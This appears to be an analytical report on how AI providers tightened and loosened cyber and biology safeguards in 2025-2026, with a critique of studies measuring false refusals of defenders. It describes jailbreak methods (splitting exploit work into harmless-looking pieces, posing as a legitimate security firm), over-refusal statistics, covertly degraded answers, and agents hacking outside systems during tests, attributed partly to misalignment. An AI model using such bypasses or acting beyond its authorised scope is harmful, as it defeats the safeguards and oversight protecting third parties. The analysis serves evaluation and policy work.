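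Anthropic believes this is roughly what happened with Amazon's technique, which got past the classifier for requests in the margin but not for the dangerous requests beyond it. On that view, the margin worked as intended, and the government treated getting into it as if it were a breach.

That response could make safeguards progressively stricter, because a provider that has to block whatever a jailbreak reaches, even inside the margin, needs a new margin around the old one. In the example, it would have to start blocking at 0.3 to stop the disguised requests, and the next jailbreak of the same kind would push the threshold to 0.1. Anthropic avoided a general reduction by training its new classifier on one behaviour. But if every report of a minor jailbreak led to another such classifier, false positives would still accumulate.

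Anthropic gives no percentage, so the width of the margin is hard to judge. The best clue is its statement that it blocks "a large fraction" of low-risk security requests, a category it considers more useful for defence than attack.

### Which defensive tasks Fable 5 blocks

After the model returned, Anthropic published a list that sorts security work into four categories.

| Category | What Anthropic intends | Examples of work defenders do |
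|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Block everything | Evading antivirus software or copying data out of a network, as part of a test |
| High-risk dual use | Block until it can limit access to known good users | Penetration testing, bug bounties, developing exploits, testing industrial control systems, finding flaws that other models can't |
| Low-risk dual use | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find, testing encryption protocols |
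| Benign use | Allow, and treat blocks as false positives | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, responding to incidents, reverse engineering malware |

Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly do some of the things it prohibits. It blocks them because it thinks they help attackers far more.

Some of Anthropic's distinctions are very fine. For example, it treats reverse engineering malware as benign but debugging malware as prohibited. Debugging here presumably means fixing a malicious program to make it work better, but analysts often run malware in a debugger to learn what it does, and a classifier might not distinguish a request for help with that from a prohibited one.

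The rule for vulnerability finding is even more awkward. Anthropic wants to block searches for flaws that other widely available models can't find and allow searches for easier ones. But a user who asks for a code review doesn't know which kind the code contains, and the classifier doesn't have that information either. As competitors release better models, more flaws should also move from the high-risk category to the low-risk one, so the policy could loosen without anyone rewriting it.

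By this rule, the flaws in Amazon's report belong in the low-risk category, because other models could find them. The government's order therefore led Anthropic to block more of the work it classes as mostly defensive. The published list doesn't show whether the order also changed the categories, because it describes only the safeguards in place after the model returned.

### A scale for jailbreaks

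Part of the problem in June was that Anthropic and the government had no common way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, with partners including Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Its five levels run from CJS-0 (no real severity) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

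Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. Breadth is how many kinds of target or attack it works on, and a jailbreak that works on a single vulnerability scores zero for breadth. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique, so one that is already public gets the maximum score.

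A jailbreak with no capability gain is rated CJS-0, regardless of its other scores. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's jailbreak would probably get that rating, since weaker models gave the same results. An assessor who expected the technique to work on harder flaws would give it a higher score.

The total from the four axes sets the minimum level. Assessors may use their judgement to raise the level, for example if the model has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, if the jailbreak will take a long time to fix, or if it becomes much worse when combined with others. They may not lower it, which prevents a company from downgrading a serious finding just before a product launch but also means nobody can correct a total that is too high. For example, a published trick that works first time on many targets could score points on three axes although it helps attackers only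 a little.

A later assessment of the same jailbreak can lower its level, as in the Log4Shell example, so the rule is less one-way than it sounds. A bigger problem is that none of the four axes covers how much a fix would disrupt legitimate users. A jailbreak whose fix would interfere with everyday debugging could get the same score as one whose fix would affect almost nobody.

### Did the order tighten the safeguards?

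The order very probably led to the tighter classifier. Anthropic made the change within three weeks and describes it as a response to the bypass in Amazon's report. Anthropic might have fixed the bypass without any order, since it regularly updates its classifiers against new jailbreaks and Amazon had already told it about this one. But it considered the finding minor, and fixing it meant more false positives in coding, one of the model's main uses. Without government pressure, the company would probably have moved more slowly or accepted fewer false positives.

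Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would make the model worse for defence. She seems to have been wrong about the fix, if Anthropic's 99% figure is accurate, and at least partly right about the effect on defence.

Much of Fable 5's strictness came before the suspension, however. Anthropic had widened the safety margin by 9 June, and the researchers who found that the model refused nearly every security prompt tested the launch-week version. The model's much greater ability to build exploits is enough to explain that caution, but politics may also have contributed. Sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear to Anthropic that this release would be the first test of an executive order on AI that the president had signed on 2 June.

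The export order was easier to reverse than the laws on hacking tools, which took at least two years to correct. But the classifier that Anthropic added to satisfy the government remained after the order was lifted. Anthropic promised to refine it, and by September some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

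The case provides less evidence on whether defenders were affected most. The additional false positives occurred in routine coding and debugging, so they affected programmers generally, including some who were fixing security flaws. But the suspension lasted longer for one group of defenders than for ordinary users. When Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

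## Have other AI safeguards been tightened after incidents, and have any been loosened?

Anthropic tightened its cyber safeguards to bring back Fable 5, then loosened them two months later, on 1 September 2026, with a new version of the model, Fable 5.1. It loosened them again with Fable 5.2 in November. Among other incidents in 2025 and 2026, some led to more refusals for customers, while others mostly changed how companies monitored or tested their own models.

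### What happened to July's cyber restrictions

With Fable 5, Anthropic had blocked a large share of searches for software flaws, including ones it considered mostly defensive. Anthropic announced in *Made with Fable 5.1* that anyone could now use the model to find vulnerabilities in human-readable source code. Requests for penetration testing, exploit writing and searches for flaws in compiled programs still go to the weaker Opus models.

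Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 explains that people who search compiled programs for flaws are more often attackers, because attackers tend not to have the source code. A classifier can apply a rule based on whether the code is compiled more easily than the earlier rule, which depended on whether other models could find the same flaw. But the new rule leaves out defenders who check closed-source commercial software.

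Anthropic had trained its July classifier to block what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do, but the new policy allows much of it. Before releasing Fable 5.1, Anthropic had the testing company Gray Swan run an automated attacker against the model, using 24 files with known flaws. The attacker got the model to identify the flaws and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them, but not to produce a working exploit. Anthropic counted all of this as permitted use, although somewhat similar behaviour had led to an export order in June.

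The launch announcement doesn't mention the July classifier, so it is unclear whether Anthropic retired or retrained it. Anthropic reports in one place that the new safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, and in another that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session, which would include correct blocks. Part of the drop comes from the change of policy on source code, not from a more accurate classifier.

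Anthropic compares the new rate of interventions with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which could mean those at launch or the stricter ones from July. Either way, Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards probably intervene less often than Fable 5's did at launch. If the 60% reduction is from the July level, they would intervene more often than at launch only if July's classifier had raised the rate to more than two and a half times the launch level, which seems unlikely for a classifier that Anthropic trained on one behaviour. The system card also says that Anthropic expects significantly fewer false positives than at launch.

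Fable 5.2, announced in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026), reduced blocks further. In *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that early tests recorded about 60% fewer cyber blocks than with Fable 5.1, about 40% fewer biology blocks, and about 55% fewer blocks overall. Penetration testing and exploit generation stayed blocked.

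The 60% cuts in September and November may not combine to leave 16% (0.4 × 0.4) of the original interventions, because September's figure is for Claude Code sessions and November's also covers two other Anthropic products. Blocks can also become rarer because users learn what not to ask or move their security work to another model. Both figures are relative, so they don't show how often defenders still get refusals.

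Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on Fable 5.1. It published more detail about Fable 5.1, whose classifiers caught essentially every example in its test of harmful cyber requests. Fable 5.1 was also about as hard to get past as Fable 5 for an automated attacker that could make up to 400 calls to the model and rewind the conversation after a block.

Outside testers hired by Anthropic had little success either. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions its testers obtained one by splitting the job into harmless-looking pieces and using a weaker model for the critical steps. Anthropic expects weaker models could produce comparable results unaided. On this evidence, the loosening reduced security only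 slightly, though Anthropic ran or commissioned all of these tests.

### Why did Anthropic loosen them?

Fable 5.1's safeguards did not become stricter even though the model became more capable, which suggests that safeguards don't simply follow a model's overall ability. Without safeguards, the underlying model turned Firefox crashes into working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts, up from 221 for its predecessor. Anthropic still chose a wider safety margin because of the model's greater cyber skills, and Fable 5.1's classifiers still trigger more often than those on Claude Opus 5, another of Anthropic's public models.

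The change makes more sense when finding flaws is considered separately from writing exploits. In a test on open-source software, the new model found a flaw in 78.7% of trials and Opus 5 in 79.4%, and everyone could already use Opus 5 to search source code. The new model was much better at writing Firefox exploits, scoring 98% against 52.4% for Opus 5. Anthropic loosened its safeguards where the new model had no advantage and kept them where it did. Its stated reason is that finding flaws in source code mostly helps defenders, but the test results support the same policy.

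Customers also had some influence. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Axios presented the September release as an attempt to keep customers through lower costs and better privacy as well as fewer blocks.

The government's threat to reimpose export controls evidently didn't stop Anthropic from loosening the safeguards on its public model. The effect on access to Mythos may have lasted longer. At the September launch, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, and Anthropic was still working with the government to give more US and foreign partners access.

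### How Anthropic loosened its biology safeguards

Anthropic added the biology safeguards on Fable 5 at launch as a precaution, not in response to an incident. It says it blocked almost all biology questions because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model's general release by weeks or months. It judged that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon help they couldn't find elsewhere.

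The blocks caught many questions unrelated to weapons. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the blocks became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

On 7 August, Anthropic replaced the classifier. Over several weeks, its staff had rewritten the classifier's "constitution", the rules for which content it blocks, and described harmless uses in much more detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, made new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. Then they checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use professional research.

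In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. People could now ask Fable 5 to explain a lab result or a symptom, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Biologists gained much less, because questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

Anthropic says its classifier became better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones, and that it also loosened the boundary so that fewer probably harmless questions fell inside the safety margin. The word "generally" allows for some extra misses, and the August announcement gives no miss rate.

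Like the cyber figure, the 85% figure has two versions. In August it covered all biology-related fallbacks. In September Anthropic applied it only to benign questions about elementary biology and medicine. The September version refers to the August update, so both describe the same cut.

Anthropic similarly eased a data storage requirement in September. It let eligible businesses use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 without the 30-day storage it had required at launch, while it finished a system that would keep the data on the customer's own cloud infrastructure. Under that system, the customer's staff would do any human review by default.

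### The hidden limits on AI development

Anthropic's quickest reversal involved a safeguard largely unrelated to security work, which applied to requests for help building the most advanced language models. According to the Fable 5 system card, published on 9 June and quoted by Willison (2026), the model would still answer these requests, but less effectively, and users wouldn't be told. Anthropic planned to weaken the answers by altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity, or using a small amount of extra training. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

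AI researchers and developers protested within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the former White House adviser Dean Ball, who called the policy "secret sabotage". The critics included people who usually agree with Anthropic about safety. By the next day, Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible.

Flagged requests would now go openly to Opus 4.8, and developers using the API would get a reason for each refusal. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed these changes but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

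Anthropic warned that making the safeguard visible would probably lead to more false positives. If people can see when a safeguard triggers, they can keep rewording a request until it gets through, so the safeguard has to cover a wider range of requests. A hidden safeguard can be narrower because it is harder to probe. Anthropic did not estimate in either of its statements how many more harmless requests the visible safeguard would catch.

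The protesters therefore got Anthropic to disclose more about the restriction but did little to loosen it. Users got better information, and anyone who received a flagged answer could now take the work elsewhere. Anthropic kept the restriction, though, and expected it to affect more people.

### Incidents that changed monitoring or testing

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign it calls GTG-1002. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as an attempt by suspected state-sponsored attackers to use Claude Code to break into about 30 organisations, with the model doing most of the work on its own. According to Anthropic's disclosure, the attackers had told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm and was running defensive tests. This gave the company good reason to distrust the explanations that real penetration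 testers give.

Anthropic banned the accounts and said it had improved its detection and classifiers for flagging malicious activity. Flagging an account for investigators is different from refusing its requests, so defenders may have noticed little change.

Since June 2026 Anthropic has also used a form of monitoring called self-assessment. After each answer, the model receives an instruction to judge whether the conversation was potentially harmful and how urgently a person should review it. On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with that classifier, which can be wrong.

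Self-assessment happens after the answer, so it doesn't withhold help by itself. A provider that monitors more can in principle block less, although the people it monitors lose some privacy. Zhang and colleagues report that the method found large-scale misuse that other methods had missed and helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. They don't say whether it made the later loosening possible.

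OpenAI changed its internal tests and its product after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. It paused some training for two weeks, improved the isolation of its training systems, and held back certain larger runs for longer. It restarted one of these on 28 August.

In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get past its cyber safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With Astra, OpenAI also added a monitor that watches for unauthorized actions by agents. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, the user may have to review the action before the agent continues. In the API, the task stops.

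The Hugging Face incident justifies the monitor better than the stricter refusals. It is weak evidence that customers needed stricter refusals, because nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face and OpenAI concluded from later tests that the safeguards already in place for customers would have prevented the break-in. Astra's "Critical" cyber rating gave OpenAI a stronger reason to tighten refusals.

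OpenAI expected the launch safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" and promised to keep adjusting them. There was little sign that restrictions on defenders had eased by the end of November, when even Daybreak Blue members got GPT-6.2 Astra with its standard safeguards.

That July, Anthropic revealed that Claude models had hacked outside companies' systems during tests, and days later the UK AI Security Institute observed similar behaviour in Mythos. According to *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* (Kobie, 2026), Anthropic attributed its incidents partly to misalignment, meaning that the models pursued aims their developers hadn't intended. It paused testing, tightened its security and adjusted its training, then announced that testing would resume under new rules. It also rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as "low", up from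 "very low".

Those rules governed Anthropic's own testing. For customers, Anthropic loosened its cyber safeguards when it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, the day Kobie's report appeared. OpenAI, however, was tightening its customer safeguards, and it published its warning about extra friction the same day. Both companies had had embarrassing break-ins that summer.

The models' capabilities may explain part of the difference. OpenAI had put Astra in its highest cyber category, while Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two risk tiers. But each company grades its own models on its own scale. Anthropic also had more to loosen, because it had made Fable 5 unusually strict in June.

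### OpenAI's promise on mental health

OpenAI's best-known promise to loosen a safeguard was about how ChatGPT handles mental health. In 2025 the company faced reports that users had become delusional or suicidal while using the chatbot, and a lawsuit from the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself. It added parental controls and began sending some sensitive conversations to a different model. Users who were in no danger complained that ChatGPT had become less useful.

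On 14 October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" and could now safely relax the restrictions "in most cases". He promised a version with more personality within weeks and erotica for verified adults in December. OpenAI released the warmer GPT-5.1 in November but postponed the adult content into 2026.

OpenAI therefore kept only part of the promise on time. A model can also become friendlier and still refuse to discuss the same subjects, so a warmer personality does not necessarily mean looser safeguards. Altman gave no measure of the restrictions, such as how many harmless conversations they affected, so it is hard to tell how far OpenAI relaxed them.

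### The cases together

The table lists launch precautions as well as responses to incidents, because several of the loosenings undid the former.

| Date | Trigger | What users noticed | Direction | Reason given | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2025 | Complaints about ChatGPT's mental-health restrictions | A promise of more personality and adult content | Looser | Better tools for serious cases | Warmer model in November; adult content postponed |
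| Nov 2025 | GTG-1002 espionage campaign | Probably little, as most changes concerned detection | Tighter | Misuse by suspected state-backed attackers | More monitoring from June 2026 |
| 9 June 2026 | Launch of the more capable Fable 5 | Fallbacks for most biology and many security requests | Tighter | Release quickly without enabling misuse | Partly undone from August |
| 10 June 2026 | Protest over hidden limits on AI development | Visible fallbacks, with a warning of more false positives | Mixed | Users should know about safeguards | Restriction itself stayed |
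| 1 July 2026 | Amazon's jailbreak report and the export order | More blocks in coding and debugging | Tighter | Stop the reported technique | Largely undone in September |
| 7 Aug 2026 | Complaints about biology blocks | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Looser | More precise classifier | Another cut of about 40% in November |
| July to Sept 2026 | Claude's break-ins during tests | No announced change in refusals | Tighter inside Anthropic | Security faults and misalignment | Return to testing under new rules |
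| 1 Sept 2026 | Complaints about Fable 5's cyber blocks | About 60% fewer cyber interventions; source-code searches allowed | Looser | Help defenders and reduce mistakes | Another cut of about 60% in November |
| Sept 2026 | Hugging Face break-in and Astra's "Critical" rating | More cyber refusals and interrupted tasks | Tighter | Greater capability and lessons from the incident | Standard safeguards still strict in November |

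The July classifier is the only close test of whether a provider will loosen a safeguard it tightened after a political incident. Anthropic largely reversed that change within two months. The biology update is evidence that the company can reverse a precaution, but that reversal was easier because no government had demanded the precaution.

Nine cases from two companies are too few to support a general rate, and six of the nine are Anthropic's decisions between June and September 2026. The table also includes only cases that somebody reported, and a company has more reason to advertise fewer refusals when it launches a product than to publicise a classifier that has become stricter. The hidden limits became known only because Anthropic described them in a 319-page document. They affected 0.03% of traffic, so users might never have noticed them.

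Models became more capable throughout the period, and most safeguard changes came with a new model. The July classifier and the August biology update are the cleanest comparisons, because Anthropic changed the safeguards but not the model. With Fable 5.1 and 5.2, the model, the classifiers and the policy all changed at once, so the fall in refusals can't be attributed to any one change alone.

The table also can't show what would have happened without the June order. Anthropic had promised at launch to reduce false positives, and it updated its biology safeguards more than three weeks before its cyber ones. The order may have delayed the cyber update, or the cyber classifier may have been harder to improve. If the order did delay the update, the delay hurt defenders during the summer, even though Anthropic later loosened the safeguards.

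## How often do AI models refuse legitimate security work?

Anthropic's announcements for Fable 5.1 and 5.2 show how far blocks fell but not how many remain. Measuring how often a model refuses defenders means sending it requests known to be legitimate and counting the refusals, which researchers have done since 2024. Their results range from almost no refusals to nearly 100%, depending on the model, the task and sometimes the account.

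### The first false refusal rate

The usual measure is the false refusal rate, which Meta's *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) defined as the percentage of benign prompts a model refuses because it mistakes them for unsafe ones. The researchers wrote "borderline" security prompts, which look malicious but aren't, and sent them to models from Meta, OpenAI and Google. A model that answers everything would have a false refusal rate of zero, so they compared each model's rate with how often it refused requests for help with real attacks.

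Several models refused fewer than 15% of the borderline prompts. Meta's own CodeLlama-70B refused 70%, but it was only about as good as other leading models at refusing attack requests, so its extra false refusals brought little benefit.

The researchers chose prompts that were hard to classify, so a defender doing ordinary work would probably have seen fewer refusals. The results also depend on which prompts were labeled benign. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of thirteen sets of test prompts, notes that Meta's paper gives no statistic for how well human raters agreed.

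Bhatt and colleagues also found that models complied with 28% of attack requests on average, down from 52% in the first edition of the tests a few months earlier. The models they tested had changed in the meantime, but the researchers saw the drop as a sign that the industry was taking the problem more seriously. The first edition didn't test for false refusals, so it's unclear whether defenders were also getting more refusals.

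### What happened to student defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 prompts written by real defenders in the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live systems while professional hackers attack them. The researchers, who work at the AI data company Scale AI, counted every refusal as a mistake because everyone who wrote a prompt had permission to defend the systems.

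The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the time, GPT-4o 10.2%, and the open-weight model Llama 3.3 6.6%. The refusal rate was highest for system hardening (making a system's settings more secure), at 43.8%. It was 34.3% for malware analysis, 22.7% for vulnerability assessment, 18.9% for incident response and 0% for log analysis.

Models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained attack vocabulary, such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", and 11.2% of other prompts. Campbell and colleagues argue that this puts defenders at a disadvantage, because they can't discuss an attack without using the attacker's words.

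Models refused students more often when the students said they had permission. They refused 21.8% of prompts with a phrase such as "blue team", the usual name for the defending side, and 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers had an AI model rewrite the first group to remove these phrases, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. The researchers suggest that models may treat a claim of permission as a sign that the request is sensitive, or as a trick they have learned to associate with jailbreaks.

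In a blog post about the study, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, Campbell (2026) adds that models seemed slightly more willing to help when a student described damage that was already happening, but he gives no figure.

### Were those really refusals?

All three models date from 2024, so the study can't show how 2026 safeguards behave. Its method also makes some of the figures less certain than they look.

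The researchers found refusals by searching the answers for set phrases. Some of these, such as "I can't help", reliably indicate a refusal, but the list also includes "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A complete answer explaining how a firewall rule stops potentially malicious traffic would therefore count as a refusal. Such phrases are natural in answers about hardening and malware, the two tasks with the highest refusal rates, so part of the difference between tasks may come from the search method.

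Three of the researchers checked the method by reading 200 answers. The search flagged 50% of them as refusals, the readers flagged 35%, and the two methods matched on 80%. Those figures imply that 65 of the 100 answers the search flagged were refusals, and that it missed five others. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their refusal rates are upper bounds.

That conclusion doesn't follow. The paper describes the 200 answers as a random sample, but a random sample would have contained about 24 flagged answers, not 100. If the researchers instead took half the sample from flagged answers and half from the others, the search's errors nearly cancel out. About 189 of the 291 flagged answers (65%) would be real refusals, and the search would have missed about 105 refusals among the other 2,099 answers (5%). The total would be 294 refusals, or 12.3% of all answers. The overall rate may therefore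 be about right even though the search mislabelled many individual answers, but five missed refusals in the sample are very few to extrapolate from.

The paper and the blog post also differ on what the 12.2% includes. The paper counts evasive and watered-down answers as refusals, while the blog post describes the 12.2% as "outright" refusals and says the rate would be higher if watered-down answers were counted. The blog post is probably more accurate, because none of the listed phrases would detect a merely vague answer.

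It also isn't clear which of the three models answered which prompts. The study counts one answer per prompt, not three. Either each model answered different prompts, so differences between the models could come from the prompts, or the 2,390 include repeats of the same prompt.

### Did attack words cause the refusals?

The paper describes the prompts without attack vocabulary as "semantically equivalent" to those with it, but they were just the other prompts in the collection. A student who writes "payload" is probably asking for something different from a student who doesn't. Isolating the effect of the vocabulary would have required pairs of prompts that differed only in those words.

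According to the study's appendix, a model rewrote refused prompts without attack terms to test whether those terms cause refusals. But the instructions printed there for the model are to remove claims of permission and keep the attack terms. The study therefore shows that refusals and attack vocabulary often occur together, but not that the vocabulary causes the refusals.

The published rates also imply that only 118 of the 2,390 prompts contained attack terms. If *n* prompts did, then 0.305*n* + 0.112(2,390 − *n*) must equal the 291 refusals, which makes *n* about 121. The published percentages are rounded, and the only whole numbers that reproduce them exactly are 36 refusals among 118 prompts. By the same method, if *m* of those 118 prompts also claimed permission, then 0.5*m* + 0.287(118 − *m*) = 36, so *m* is 10.

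| Prompts | Number | Refusals | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With attack terms | 118 | 36 | 30.5% |
| Without attack terms | 2,272 | 255 | 11.2% |
| With attack terms and a claim of permission | 10 | 5 | 50.0% |
| With attack terms only | 108 | 31 | 28.7% |

The appendix has no counts that would confirm this, but the numbers in the table give the published ratio of 2.72 between the first two rates and a significance statistic very close to the published one.

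Students who used attack terms and said they had permission were refused on five of ten prompts, a 50% rate that the paper calls "particularly striking". If claiming permission made no difference, ten prompts picked at random from the 118 would still include five or more refusals about 15% of the time.

The difference between 30.5% and 11.2% is much too large to be due to chance. But 255 of the 291 refusals came from prompts with no attack terms, so the vocabulary can't explain most of them. The researchers also trained programs to predict refusals and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A program given only whether a prompt contained attack terms or a claim of permission scored 0.572, while one given a numerical representation of the whole prompt's meaning scored 0.827. This suggests the models were probably reacting more to what the students asked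 for than to single words.

### Did claiming permission backfire?

The evidence on permission is a little stronger because the researchers tested it by rewriting prompts. The published rates imply that roughly 135 prompts contained a claim of permission, and that the rewriting reduced refusals from about 29 to about 18.

Some of that drop may be chance. Models don't always respond the same way to the same prompt, and the paper describes the rewritten prompts as ones that models had refused. Models would probably have answered some of those prompts if the researchers had sent them again unchanged, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

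The rewriting sometimes changed more than the claim of permission. In the paper's example, a student asks for a program that scans every web application on a network and tries default passwords every five seconds, to train "cyber athletes" for a competition try-out. In the rewritten version, the try-out becomes a "challenge" and the purpose becomes improving "our skills" rather than training athletes. Caution is also understandable with this request, because it describes an attack tool whatever the student meant to do with it.

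The study's definition of a claim of permission was also broad. It included "our network" and "our system", which a defender might use without meaning to claim permission.

The rates for each task have a similar problem. The paper doesn't give the number of prompts per task, so the 43.8% refusal rate for system hardening could mean 7 refusals out of 16 prompts or 70 out of 160. Each prompt also counted towards only one task, so a question about hardening a server against malware went under malware analysis.

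The study shows that students got refusals, but not whether the refusals hurt their defence. Its methods section describes a comparison between each team's refusal rate and its competition score, but neither the results nor the appendix includes it. A correlation would have been weak evidence anyway, since struggling teams may ask for different kinds of help. The appendix also has a heading on checking the labels given to the prompts, with no text beneath it.

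### How newer models compare

Models didn't become steadily stricter after 2024. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) tested eight models from late 2025 and early 2026 on offensive tasks. One experiment examined whether models notice that they are working on a live production system. Six models refused at most 5% of the time, including Claude Opus 4.5, which never refused. GPT-5.2 refused most often, 62% of the time, and GPT-5.1 Codex refused 21 times. A model that carries out attacks on request will seldom refuse a defender, so most defenders who used these models as agents at that time probably met few refusals.

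By the autumn of 2026 the strictest models were refusing far more. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 430 vulnerable programs. For each program, separate requests asked the model to find and explain a flaw, write a proof of concept, and write a working exploit. For one flaw in the programming language PHP, a proof of concept makes PHP crash, while an exploit gives an attacker remote control of the server.

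Three security experts scored each proof of concept from 1 to 4 by how far it would take someone towards a real attack. The researchers treated those scored 1 or 2 as safe, along with all requests to explain flaws. That made 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones.

Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. All five refused all 157 requests for safer proofs of concept. They differed on the 430 requests to explain a flaw, which are the closest of the three request types to everyday defence. The published rates imply that GPT-6 Astra refused 5 of these, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 104 and Claude Opus 5.5 refused 209.

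Astra therefore behaved almost exactly as if it followed a rule to explain flaws but never demonstrate them. Most of its refusals of safe requests look like the result of policy, since OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to stop most proof-of-concept work. The refusals by Opus 5.5 are harder to defend, because by September Anthropic allowed anyone to search source code for flaws with Fable 5.1. If the same policy applies to Opus 5.5, its classifier wrongly blocked nearly half of these requests.

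The two remaining closed models answered some of the risky requests but were poor at telling them from safe ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 93% of the safer proofs of concept but only 76% of the more dangerous ones. The three open-weight models hardly refused anything, which would make them much more convenient for defenders and attackers alike. GLM 5.3 never refused, and the other two refused 5 and 10 of the 1,290 requests.

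Nearly all the closed models' refusals (99.5%) came from the providers' filters or from fallbacks, not from the model declining in its own words. The researchers tried adding an explanation to requests for 50 of the programs, for example that the user worked on the software's security team or was testing it for a client. This made little difference to three of the five models they tried. Opus 5.5 answered 39 of 73 safe requests without an explanation but only 27 to 37 with one, depending on the explanation. Explanations mainly led GPT-5.6 Terra to answer more of the risky requests.

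This is better evidence that explaining oneself can backfire than the student study provides, because the requests were otherwise identical. But the result comes from one model and a small set of requests, and Saebo and colleagues ran each test only once. Some of them work at the company depthfirst, though they declare no competing financial interests. The line between safe and risky is also debatable. When two of the experts scored the same proof of concept, they agreed on which side it fell 82% of the time.

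### Why the same model gets different results

Refusal rates depend heavily on how researchers run the test. In *MobileCybench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attack 13 Android apps. Opus 4.8 refused in 25.0% of its runs and Opus 5 in 42.4%, even though the researchers had the verified access that Anthropic gives to security professionals. They saw no refusals in the transcripts they had from GPT-5.6 Sol. In the *CyberDualEval* tests, however, the same model refused every request for a proof of concept or an exploit. The two groups used different software to run the model and gave it different tasks, and OpenAI can apply different safeguards to different accounts. Neither paper shows which of these factors affected the results.

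The Claude models' refusals are easier to explain, at least in part. Half of the tasks involved building a malicious app to install on the victim's phone, which resembles the malware development that Anthropic prohibits. When the agents had the target app without its source code, Opus 4.8 refused in 34.6% of the runs that called for a malicious app but in only 4.3% of those that attacked the target app's server from outside. Opus 5 refused in more than 40% of both, so the ban on malware can't be the whole explanation.

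Refusals are also harder to count with agents than with chatbots, because an agent may work for hours before a filter stops it. In the Android tests, 11 of the 66 runs with a refusal still produced a successful attack, because the agent had already saved its work or carried on afterwards. In the *CyberDualEval* tests, Opus 4.8 processed about 247,000 tokens (roughly, pieces of words) on average before a refusal, whereas nearly all of Astra's refusals came immediately. Early and late refusals each count as one, although a late refusal can waste far more of a defender's time and money.

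### OpenAI's own figures

Providers rarely publish refusal rates for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) is an exception. It reports how often four versions of its models completed a set of advanced security requests, such as getting around a login and chaining several exploits together.

| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
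| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue access | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

OpenAI built the test to show how much more its specialised cyber models, which only approved users can get, will do than the standard model. The standard model's 1.5% therefore doesn't mean that it refuses 98.5% of legitimate security work. One example request is for a Mac program that bypasses the system's password prompts and decrypts Chrome's stored cookies. A penetration tester might need that, but so might someone stealing accounts. Most of these refusals are policy blocks. OpenAI doesn't say how many requests the test contains.

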